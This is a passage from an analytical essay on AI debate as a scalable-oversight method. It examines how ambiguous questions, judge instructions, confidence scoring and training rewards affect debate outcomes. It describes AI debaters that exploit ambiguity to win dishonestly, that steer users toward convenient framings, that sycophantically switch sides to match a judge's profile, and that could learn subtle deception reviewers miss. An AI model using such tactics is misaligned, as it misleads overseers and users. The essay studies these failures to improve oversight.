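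Results on filtered questions may also be a poor guide to ambiguous ones. For example, Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. A judge has little reason to ask what a word means when the question is clear, but when it is ambiguous, asking might be the best way to find out that the debaters are using the word differently.

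A more basic problem is that the filter needs people who already know the answer. Debate is meant for questions that no person can answer reliably, and nobody could do the untimed annotators' job on those questions. Filtering is useful for testing debate under controlled conditions, but it can't protect a judge who has to use debate in practice.

The filter also conflicts with the choice of wrong answer. Khan and colleagues paired each keyed answer with the best distractor to stop their AI debaters from conceding. Developers had trained the models to be honest, so a model that had to defend an obviously false answer would often concede. This makes debate look better than it is, since a judge can easily pick the right answer when one side concedes. Models conceded less often with the best distractor, and the researchers explained that a story can be "ambiguous enough" that a model is willing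 to argue the wrong side. They therefore wanted questions that were clear to annotators but still gave the dishonest debater something to argue.

Those aims conflict if the wrong answer is tempting because it is partly true, and the annotators' ratings don't separate this case from one where the answer is tempting but false. The label "best distractor" is also unreliable. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.71 for the answers to the questions, but only 0.21 for the choice of best distractor and 0.12 for the context rating that both experiments used in their filters.

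One alternative is to draw the wrong answer at random. If one of the three wrong options is defensible, a random draw will select it only a third of the time, whereas annotators looking for a tempting option will probably pick it more often. But random draws will also make the dishonest debater defend absurd answers more often.

### How later experiments chose their questions

Later researchers have mostly reused earlier sets of questions or moved to subjects where answers are easier to check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They tested AI debaters and AI judges on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. For QuALITY, they used the 400 training questions that had passed Khan and colleagues' filter. For most other multiple-choice tests, they paired the correct answer with a random wrong one.

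Outside QuALITY, they did little to remove unclear questions. They dropped only business ethics from the MMLU exam, because it lacked clearly correct and incorrect answers. They kept virology, where Gema and colleagues found many errors.

Their error analysis is the best available comparison between clear and unclear questions under the same conditions. It covers 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, which a program generates from formal rules. The wrong answers in PrOntoQA come from swapping "is" and "is not" in a correct chain of reasoning, which leaves little room to argue about meaning. The other twelve were about TruthfulQA questions, which people wrote to tempt AI systems into repeating common misconceptions.

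In six of the twelve TruthfulQA debates, the question was naturally ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit their answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. None of the PrOntoQA errors involved ambiguity. Eleven were logical mistakes by the judge, and the other was caused by poor debating by the honest side.

When nobody had filtered the questions for clarity, ambiguity was the most common cause of error in a small sample of twelve debates. The same debaters and judge had no such trouble on the logic puzzles. The result shows that arguments about meaning can win debates between AI systems, which the error analysis on filtered questions could not have shown. It doesn't show that ambiguous questions caused more than their share of errors, because Kenton and colleagues don't report how many TruthfulQA questions are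 ambiguous.

Kenton and colleagues also decided not to let judges question the debaters, citing Khan and colleagues' finding that doing so made no difference. That finding came from debate questions selected for clarity, so it may not apply to TruthfulQA, where a judge could have asked the honest debater whether the opponent's interpretation was reasonable.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went back to a looser selection, using QuALITY's hard questions with the best distractor. They don't mention a further check for clarity. They trained their debater on 1,252 questions, almost exactly the number of hard questions in QuALITY's training set, so they can't have removed many. On 433 test questions, a GPT-4-Turbo model they had trained as a judge was right 77% of the time.

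This is slightly better than the 75.6% that an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge scored on the filtered questions. If unclear questions greatly reduced accuracy, we might expect a lower score on the looser selection. But training had made the judge more accurate, which could have offset any harm, so this comparison can't isolate the filter's effect either.

Arnesen and colleagues published one debate about why a family is travelling together. The answer options are that they are missionaries who want to colonize new planets or that they see a chance to make money. One debater quotes a woman who looks forward to having many children and building up a community, and calls this a mark of missionary colonization. The other quotes a grandfather boasting about the fortune he has made. Neither quotation gives a reason for the trip, and each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting the evidence. A judge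 who sees only this exchange has to decide how loosely to read "missionaries" and whether having money shows a wish to make more.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debates on those of Kenton and colleagues. Other recent experiments use tasks where a program can often check the answer, such as the coding and reasoning tasks in a February 2026 study that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites. Such tasks make a wrong answer key less likely, but the problem itself can still be underspecified, as the OpenAI researchers found with their physics questions.

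Carro and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy both before and after the debate. This reduces the effect of defective questions, because a wrong answer key that lowers both scores largely cancels out of the difference. In one of their comparisons, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell from 85% to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant. We can't tell from these scores whether a debater caused such a fall by making a clear question look unclear. Carro and colleagues also introduced protocols with several judges for each debate. If those judges all read the same transcript, pooling their verdicts would correct only for the judges' mistakes, not the debaters'. The pooling by Khan and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of mistake.

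Liu and colleagues filtered the debates themselves. They had an AI judge score each side from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including written clarity, evidence and responsiveness, and kept a debate only if both sides scored at least 27 out of 30. This removes clumsy and evasive debates, but "clarity" here means fluent writing, so a debater who shifts the meaning of a word smoothly enough could still score well.

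## What should the judge be told to decide?

Filters remove many ambiguous questions but miss some, and people who use debate outside an experiment may have no filter. Judges therefore need to know what counts as a correct verdict when a question is ambiguous. Researchers have proposed three standards, each of which blocks some arguments that exploit ambiguity but makes others more effective. None of the experiments compares the standards directly, so the case for choosing one rests on transcripts and reasoning.

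### Three standards

In the original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". This standard doesn't favour a debater who only complains that a question is unclear, since the complaint says little about the dispute. Irving and colleagues also treat switching arguments as admitting defeat. If a debater proposes Alaska for a vacation and switches to Hawaii halfway through, the opponent's suggestion of Bali wins. By the same rule, a debater who starts with one reading of a question and retreats to another should lose, provided the judge notices.

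However, a judge can't tell whether a statement is useful without deciding which question it should help answer. In "The Spy in the Elevator", the spy's seizure of the elevator helps explain why Rice could not leave on one day, but not why he never leaves. A judge who has accepted the narrower question will find the statement that the spy seized the elevator both true and useful. The standard therefore gives little protection against a dishonest debater who picks a convenient reading at the start and says only true things.

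Barnes and Christiano made their debates about which answer is better rather than whether a claim is true, because they considered truth too ambiguous a test. Their example was "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so people disagree about whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false. A judge who only compares answers doesn't have to settle that. Comparing answers also weakens attacks that read an answer too literally. In "The Soul Eaters", the answer marked correct is slightly inexact because the ship's plates do come on, though too late. It can still be better than a wrong answer. Claiming that both answers are defensible also achieves less, because one may still be better.

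The drawback is that debaters can argue about what "better" means. An answer can be better because it is more precise, more complete or closer to the wording of the question, and a dishonest debater will argue for whichever criterion favors its answer. The consultant in "Muck Man" did something similar by ranking superhuman powers above a shorter prison sentence.

Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. This ties the question's meaning to what the writer had in mind, which helps judges reject strained readings. For example, someone who wanted to know why Rice was stuck at home one morning would not have written "never leaves". But the standard also gives debaters a reason to argue about the writer instead of the story, and it lets judges use clues unrelated to the story, such as which option looks like an invented distractor.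 It also has no equivalent in ordinary use, where nobody has marked an answer.

The table shows how I would expect the standards to apply to three of the published questions.

| Question | Most useful true statements | Better answer | Answer the writer marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Pashkov sold the arms ("The Cool War") | Favours the debater who reveals the planted invoice | Scapegoats, if what he did counts for more than what he said | Scapegoats |
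| The primary benefit of becoming a changeling ("Muck Man") | Favours the debater who quotes the story more fully | Depends on whose benefit counts | Efficient labour and shorter sentences |
| The two doctors' specialties ("Rx") | Favours the debater who reveals that they are medicine and surgery | Unclear, because both answers are false | "Unknown" |

### How a judge got "Rx" right

In "Rx", the dishonest debater had to defend "Blood, Brain" and the honest debater "Unknown", though the doctors' fields are medicine and surgery. After quoting the passage that shows this, the dishonest debater suggested that the question writer might have mistaken blood for the Red Doctor's specialty because he handles blood chemistry and searches for a vein in a patient's arm. The debater admitted that the evidence for brains was weaker.

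The honest debater, who wrote an opening statement without seeing the opponent's, wrongly said that the doctors had no specialties and split the work equally. The debater also made the fair point that nothing linked the Green Doctor to brains. The judge stayed at 50% and asked for another round.

In that round, the dishonest debater showed that the claim was false by quoting the Green Doctor, who hands over a case because it is medical. On brains, the debater could only guess that a writer who had thought of blood might contrast it with another part of the body. The honest debater called this grasping at straws. The judge decided that if "Blood, Brain" was wrong, "Unknown" could win by default, and put 60% on it.

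The judge's reasoning doesn't support "Unknown" as a true answer. The passage about medicine and surgery refutes both options, but the judge counted it only against the debater who had pointed it out. If the other debater had admitted the mistake instead, the same reasoning could have led to "Blood, Brain".

The less accurate debater also received the higher reward. Under the debaters' logarithmic scoring rule, the one who reported the specialties correctly scored −1.32 and the one who denied that they existed scored −0.74. Training an AI system on results like this would discourage it from admitting that its assigned answer is wrong.

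This verdict counts as a success in the accuracy figures, just as a verdict at 99% would. But it shows only that the judge matched the answer key, which a coin flip would have done half the time. Telling the judge to reward the most useful true statements would not have fixed the problem, because the more truthful debater was also defending a false answer.

A better solution would be to let debaters give their own answers. In Irving and colleagues' version, a debater could have answered "medicine and surgery". Barnes and Christiano likewise let debaters propose alternatives to their opponents' answers to subquestions. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers so that one debater would always defend the correct one. This makes accuracy easy to measure but fails when neither option is correct.

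### Reporting doubt

The "Rx" judge could at least report being unsure. The New York scoring rule is log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability given to the answer marked correct and *t* is the number of extra rounds. The table gives scores without the 0.05*t* penalty.

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Score if it is the keyed answer | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
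| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 |
| 75% | −0.42 | −2.00 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |

A judge who is 60% sure gets the best average score by reporting 60%. That report averages −0.97, whereas reporting 90% averages −1.42, because the large loss when the judge is wrong outweighs the small gain when it is right. Under a forced choice, the same judge would have to pick an answer, and its verdict would look the same as a confident one.

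The penalty for extra rounds gives judges a reason to end an unproductive debate. By my calculation, a judge at 50% confidence has to expect to reach about 63% for one more round to be worth the penalty. In the AI debate on "The Cool War", the judge asked for six extra rounds, for a total penalty of 0.30, and ended at 65%. Moving from 50% to 65% improves the score by only about 0.07 on average.

Judges often did worse than if they had admitted ignorance at the start, which would have scored −1. Human debate was the only one of the four conditions with a better average than that, at −0.89. The averages for human consultancy and the two AI conditions were between −1.16 and −1.24, and Michael and colleagues note that the average judge in those three conditions would have been better off flipping a coin at the beginning.

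A single probability doesn't show what the judge is unsure about, though. A judge at 50% may not know what happened in the story, or may know what happened but not which reading to use. Asking the judge for a probability under each reading, and for how likely each reading is, would distinguish these cases. This would take the judge more time and require someone to list the readings.

Letting judges report doubt also leaves dishonest debaters a reason to create ambiguity, because a losing debater gains from an even split. Michael and colleagues mention a fallback where judges decide a debate only when one side has positively proved its case. This would stop a dishonest debater from winning just by creating doubt. But the judge could no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it, and honest debaters would struggle whenever the story only implies the answer.

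Debaters may also need a way to express doubt. Barnes and Christiano describe a case where an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever estimate turns out closer, the exaggerated one wins 98% of the time. They therefore proposed scoring debaters' probabilities with a rule similar to the judge's. With base-2 logarithms, the exaggerator gains about 0.03 when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.12. Under such a rule, an honest debater could admit that a second reading might be the intended one without conceding the debate.

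### Does low confidence pick out ambiguous questions?

If judges were less confident about ambiguous questions, researchers could discard the low-confidence verdicts. Khan and colleagues tried this with human judges, though not to detect ambiguity. In debates where judges only read the transcript, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%.

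Out of every 100 verdicts, the rule therefore keeps about 61 right ones and 4 wrong ones. The 35 it rejects must include about 27 right ones and 8 wrong ones. The rule removes two-thirds of the errors, but most of the verdicts it rejects are correct.

Those numbers suggest that low confidence mostly reflected difficulty or caution. If the rejected debates had all been toss-ups, only 17 or 18 of the 35 verdicts would have been right. The judges were also generally less confident than their accuracy justified. The experiment can't show what would happen with ambiguous questions, because the filter had removed most of them.

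The New York transcripts give a small hint. Four sessions used the same question about Pashkov, so the wording was equally ambiguous in each. Judges finished with 99% confidence in the keyed answer in the human debate and the AI consultancy, and 65% in the AI debate. In the human consultancy, they finished with 60% confidence in the wrong answer. A 75% threshold would have kept the two 99% verdicts and rejected the others.

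The judge in the AI consultancy had little reason to be 99% confident. The consultant, GPT-4, defended the keyed answer but never mentioned the planted invoice, which is the best evidence for it. The judge asked GPT-4 to argue for the other side, got a half-hearted paragraph, and moved from 50% to 99% after one more answer. In these sessions, confidence seems to have depended more on how the expert presented the case than on whether the question was clear.

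Stated confidence is even less useful with AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that their judges were consistently overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers, and apparently remained more than 98% confident in a quarter of those cases. Checking whether a verdict stays the same after the swap may therefore be a better way to detect doubt than asking the model how sure it is, although a reversal wouldn't show that ambiguity was the cause.

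### What the instructions leave out

Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to choose the correct answer from the evidence, to trust only verified quotations, and to consider the strengths and weaknesses of each side's arguments. The judges then had to answer A or B. The prompt doesn't define "correct" or cover words with several meanings, disputed definitions or ties.

The debaters' prompt may even have encouraged them to move away from an awkward definition. It told them the judge would deduct points for repeating arguments and award points for new ones. An honest debater who needs to restate what a word means could easily take that as a reason not to.

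It might help to tell judges to ignore a debater's complaint that a question is unclear unless the debater names two reasonable readings and shows that they lead to different answers. Michael and colleagues already let judges place this kind of burden on debaters, but neither they nor Khan and colleagues report testing instructions about ambiguity.

Telling a judge to watch for ambiguity might help the judge spot a changed definition, but it might also make a manufactured ambiguity sound more plausible. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with false presuppositions. To test this, researchers could give judges the same transcripts with and without the instruction, using both clear and ambiguous questions.

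Judges may not follow their instructions. Khan and colleagues told AI judges not to trust unverified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed them. Human judges also add their own rules. Michael and colleagues didn't tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious one. In "Jupiter's Joke", that habit led a judge to the wrong answer after an honest debater made a factual mistake.

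A judge may learn more from examples than from instructions. When Khan and colleagues added two to four past debates with their correct answers to GPT-4-Turbo's prompt, its accuracy rose by about six percentage points. The examples came from the New York debates, so the model may have learned from them how to weigh evidence, how to guess which answers question writers mark as correct, or both.

### Asking what a word means

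A judge who is unsure about a word can also ask what it means. In pilot experiments, Michael and colleagues found that judges who couldn't take part in the debate were left with basic confusions, so they let judges comment on every turn.

Khan and colleagues found that human judges did not benefit from questioning the debaters. They also tested AI judges on a larger set of 400 questions, and accuracy fell when GPT-4-Turbo asked questions during the debate.

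Asking for definitions may still be useful despite this result. The experiment used questions selected for clarity and gave the judge only two chances to speak in a three-round debate. The AI judge's prompt suggested probing suspicious claims, exposing inconsistencies and pointing out unverified quotations, but it didn't suggest asking what anyone meant.

A more basic problem with asking the debaters for a definition is that their answer is just another argument for their own side. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to answer the judge's questions in whatever way best supported their side, and reminded them that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. If the dispute depends on a definition, the two debaters will also give conflicting ones, which at least shows the judge where they disagree.

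The judge's own definition can also cause problems. In the human consultancy on "The Cool War", the judge pointed to the word "why" and asked for Pashkov's thoughts or something from his own perspective. This request favoured the wrong answer because the consultant could quote Pashkov's remark about disturbances near the United States, whereas the evidence for the frame-up is in Pashkov's actions. The consultant repeated the remark, and the judge apologised and accepted it as evidence of Pashkov's intentions.

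In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, debaters could ask a "question-definer" with no stake in the result to rule on what the original problem meant. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and could read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications were normal. They saw neither the debate nor the answer, so they had no obvious way to favour one side, though a debater could still try to ask a leading question. Barnes and Christiano don't report how much this improved accuracy.

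A question-definer could have settled whose "primary benefit" the "Muck Man" question meant, and whether "why" in the question about "The Cool War" asks for the stated motive or the real one. Defining the question would not have helped with "Rx", where everyone understood the question but the answer key was wrong.

In ordinary use, the person who asked the question could do this job. Someone who asks where to go on vacation can say whether warm weather matters more than a low price. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could get this information from a user profile, infer it from what the person says, or ask before committing to an answer. They also warn that a debater could use the conversation to persuade the person to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against that person's interests.

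## What happens when a question has no single right answer?

When people use debate to answer their own questions, there is no answer key, and the right answer can depend on why they are asking. Debaters can ask them their purpose. Experiments on contested questions suggest that if debaters don't ask, the verdict will depend heavily on who is judging. Training on such verdicts could teach debaters to look for convenient readings of the question instead of true answers.

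### Finding out what the user means

Michael and colleagues point out that the meaning of a real question depends on the user's situation, goals, values and reasons for asking. Debaters can get these from a profile, infer them or ask about them, and what they learn can change the whole debate.

Suppose Ana is choosing between two flats and asks which is closer to her office. Mill Street is 3 km away, but there is no direct bus and the walk takes 40 minutes. Park Road is 8 km away, but the train takes 20 minutes. One debater argues for Mill Street using a map, and the other argues for Park Road using a train timetable. Both are telling the truth, so neither can refute the other.

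If "closer" means distance, Ana would choose Mill Street, and if it means travel time, she would choose Park Road. As long as she gives both readings equal weight, she stays at 50% on each street, however good the map and the timetable are. Suppose the debaters first ask why she wants to be close, and she says she commutes every weekday and wants to spend less time travelling. The map no longer matters much, and the debate can move to more relevant facts, such as how often the train is cancelled. If she had said she works nights and has to get home after the last train, Mill Street would have been the better answer to the same question.

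Each way of learning this has a weakness. A profile might record Ana's working hours but not that she is about to change jobs. Debaters who infer her purpose may guess wrong without her noticing. Asking her is more direct, but the debater for Mill Street could ask whether she would like to be able to walk home when the trains stop, and most people would say yes. The debater could then treat distance as the agreed meaning, and Ana would end up with a 40-minute walk twice a day.

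Michael and colleagues warn about this danger. It should help if debaters gather the information before taking sides, because they then have less reason to ask leading questions. They might still steer Ana towards whichever reading is easiest to argue about.

This manipulation would be hard to detect. There is no answer key to check the verdict against, so a user who has accepted a bad framing looks just like a user who got a good answer. Theory may not help either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. By that standard, Ana's answer is correct even if a debater talked her into the framing behind it.

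### Controversial claims with an answer key

People can disagree strongly about a question that has a clear answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had copies of GPT-4o debate 121 claims about COVID-19. Of the 68 human judges, half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge called a claim true or false before and after a three-round debate or consultancy. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

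The researchers selected claims that reliable sources could verify, and counted a verdict as correct if it matched an expert's label, which the expert had checked against scientific articles. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with strong prior beliefs, but not that it can handle questions with several defensible answers. One example claim is that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. That wording leaves much less room for argument than "Do masks work?", where debaters could disagree about what counts as working.

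We can't tell whether debaters gained anything by arguing about definitions. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts, and both models found debaters citing conflicting evidence on about 67% of the claims. But the reported strategies don't include arguing about definitions. The models might have labeled such arguments as "critical thinking" or "alternative explanations", each of which they found on roughly a quarter of the claims.

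In a second study, AI judges played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. They were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew these profiles and 77.3% when they didn't. Sharing the profiles didn't visibly reduce accuracy here, perhaps because an opponent could still point to evidence against a false claim.

### Questions with no key

Giving an AI debater a profile of the judge may be riskier when there is no fact to check. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They first recorded which side each of four AI models normally took. They then described a judge who would probably take the opposite side, and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched without a description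 of the judge.

A debater who knows a user's values could therefore use them to work out what the user means, as Michael and colleagues hoped, or just to tell the user what they want to hear, which is sycophancy. On a question of values, it may be hard to tell the two apart.

This experiment had no correct verdicts, so the researchers measured how often each debater won. They used another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge and told it to be objective. It tended to choose the same side of a question whoever was arguing. Agreement was 77.7% across repeated consultancies, 84.5% across debates where both sides wrote at once, and 85.9% across debates where they took turns. If these figures are the share of verdicts that went to the more popular side, coin flips would have produced about 64%, 58% and 61%.

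The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, though one side of some dilemmas may have been easier to defend. If they are right, debates like these mostly reflect the judge's existing opinion. That may be acceptable when the judge is the user, whose values ought to count, but it is worse when an AI judge decides on the user's behalf, because the decision then reflects the AI's values instead.

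The experiment provides little evidence about disputed terms. Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions and dropped 155 because at least one model changed its answer when they reworded the question. Dropping them made the models' views easier to measure, but probably also removed many of the questions where wording mattered most.

### Letting the judge declare a tie

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) allowed a neutral verdict. They collected about 900 questions that people disagree on or that nobody knows the answer to, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether there are parallel universes. When a dataset recorded people's answers, they generally kept only the questions where no more than 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

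Some of these questions depend on the meaning of a word. In one, Joe is late to collect his son from school because he stops to help an injured person. A neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car. Did Joe cause his son's injury? Two debaters could agree on what happened but disagree about whether "cause" means that the injury would not have happened without Joe's delay, or that Joe was to blame for it.

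The researchers tested five models, which newer ones have since surpassed. Each model first answered the questions directly, with the option of staying neutral. Then two copies debated each question for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. Across the five models and seven kinds of question, neutral verdicts were less common after debate in 32 of 35 comparisons. GPT-4o's rate of neutral answers, for example, fell by 58 percentage points on controversial questions but by only 8 on questions about causes, such as the one about Joe.

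The exceptions all involved Llama models. One kind of question gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two events better explains how the beginning led to the end. Neutral verdicts on these questions rose by 49 points for the smaller Llama model and 15 for the larger one, which Radharapu and colleagues take as a sign that debate can help a model recognise competing perspectives. But neutral verdicts fell by 72 points for Mistral 7B on the same questions, so the increase is not a general effect of debate.

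The researchers also had each model judge a short case for each side, without rebuttals. Full debate compared favourably with this, producing neutral verdicts more often in 33 of the 35 comparisons. Most of the lost neutrality may therefore come from asking a model to compare two one-sided cases, with the rebuttals restoring some of it. However, the two set-ups also differed in length and in how the researchers handled the order of the answers, so the rebuttals may not explain the whole difference.

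The researchers then tried every combination of judge and debater. The table shows how often each judge declared a tie across the five debaters.

| Judge | Lowest tie rate | Highest tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 65% |

Changing the debaters moved the tie rate by at most 7 points, while changing the judge could move it by more than 50. The questions were the same, so a tie from one of these judges is better evidence of how that judge decides than of how ambiguous the question is.

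A tie can also reflect the debaters' skill. When the researchers had models score each side's case separately, the models often gave equal scores because both cases were well written. So a good writer could earn a tie for a poor answer.

Radharapu and colleagues count neutrality as the desirable result on their questions, but acknowledge that it isn't always right. They mention that drinking alcohol is legal in some countries and not in others. Someone who asks whether it is legal needs an answer for the country they are in, so a debater should ask which country that is. Asking the user wouldn't help with a question about parallel universes, because nobody knows the answer. The answer to a question about live music depends on the listener's taste. A judge who can only say "tie" gives the same verdict in all three cases.

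### What training would reward

These verdicts matter more if developers use them to train debaters, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever won. If judges reward clever readings of the question over true answers, debaters will learn to produce such readings instead of learning to find and defend true answers.

Mistaken verdicts teach debaters to exploit ambiguity when they favor one tactic over others. Suppose 1,000 training debates are about questions with two equally good readings. If the judge effectively picks winners at random, neither reading has a lasting advantage and debaters learn nothing useful about which one to choose. But if the side that defines the key term first wins 550 of the debates, debaters will learn to define terms early, in whatever way suits their answer. They may then do the same on clear questions, creating ambiguity where there was none.

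The opponent is also learning, and could become better at showing that a definition is strained. This is the main reason to expect debate to do better than training with a single model. An opponent did help in the 2026 experiment on mathematics, but Kenton and colleagues warn that tasks with ambiguous correctness may behave differently, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer to check. An opponent can point to a wrong step in mathematics, but in the debate about Ana's flats it can only offer another reading, which the judge may not prefer.

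*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in AI systems that do safety research. Much of this research has no clear standard of success, and experts may reasonably disagree about the results. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. A debater trained this way might stop using the obvious shifts of meaning that judges catch but continue using the subtle ones.

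### What the safety case assumes about people

The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what would have to be true for debate training to make an AI system safe, using the example of an agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges actually face. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, but not systematic ones, and think getting good human judgments will be one of the hardest parts of the plan.

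They limit the agent to technical questions that involve no value judgments. This excludes most of the questions that Radharapu and colleagues used, but some ambiguity remains. One of their own sample tasks is to decide which rule is "appropriate" for choosing what information an AI agent should keep at hand. A rule that saves money might make the AI agent forget more, and the task doesn't specify how to weigh the savings against the forgetting. Two debaters could agree on every measurement and still recommend different rules.

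Buhl and colleagues also recognise that a debater could define a term differently in different parts of an argument. The protocol in their sketch doesn't prevent this, but they hope later protocols can combine it with cross-examination, which does.

One idea is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) turns this into a rule. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore replace the human's answers to up to 1% of questions with his own. Alice can win only if she has an argument that would still hold if the answers to any 1% of questions were wrong. An argument that depends on a single doubtful human judgment would probably fail.

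It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% error rate should apply to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most of their debates into that 1%. Ambiguous questions would be an obvious choice. In a comment, researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could check the error rate when there are no correct answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply was to pay for more careful human answers where possible, or to increase the number of replacements Bob is allowed until debate stops being useful, then reduce it a little.

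The rule also assumes that a human answer is either right or wrong. If judges always take "closer" to mean distance, we can't say whether they are wrong until we know what Ana wants. Bob could replace their answer with one based on travel time, but that would only substitute one reading for the other.

Later experiments confirm that people make systematic errors as judges. Liu and colleagues found that a debater's style could shift verdicts regardless of whether the debater was right. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier studies in which simple methods of supervising AI seemed to work well. It concludes that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had information the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Users may keep this advantage when the question concerns their own purpose. However much information a model has about trains, Ana is still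 the best source on why she wants to live near her office, provided that someone asks her before suggesting an answer.

Using several judges may also help. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people in a weighted vote, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of their methods for combining verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges. The questions in these experiments had right answers, but on an ambiguous question, a split vote could be a useful warning that people are reading it differently. If all the judges share a habit, though, such as taking every word literally, they may agree and still misunderstand the user.

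### Should the judge have to choose?

The best argument for using debate on ambiguous questions is that it can reveal the ambiguity. A single assistant might tell Ana that Mill Street is closer and never mention the train. A debater assigned to Park Road has a reason to mention the train, even if that debater is neither honest nor helpful. Ana then learns that her question had two readings, which may be more useful to her than either answer. This works only if the debaters' answers depend on different readings, because if both debaters measure distance, Ana may never hear about travel time.

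The argument against forcing a choice is that it hides what the debate revealed. Rahman and colleagues' judges had to call each claim true or false. When Radharapu and colleagues questioned GPT-4o without offering a neutral option, it often picked a side, so the lack of neutral answers didn't show that the model treated only one answer as defensible. A system that reports only the winner would give Ana the answer "Park Road" without the reason, even if the whole debate had been about what "closer" means.

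A tie is more honest but not much more helpful, since Ana still has to choose a flat. A better verdict would recommend Park Road if she will take the train and Mill Street if she has to walk. None of these experiments allowed the judge to give a conditional verdict. Dishonest debaters would probably try to exploit that option, because "it depends" is better for them than losing. But they would have to name the fact about Ana that the answer depends on, and she could tell the judge whether it is true.
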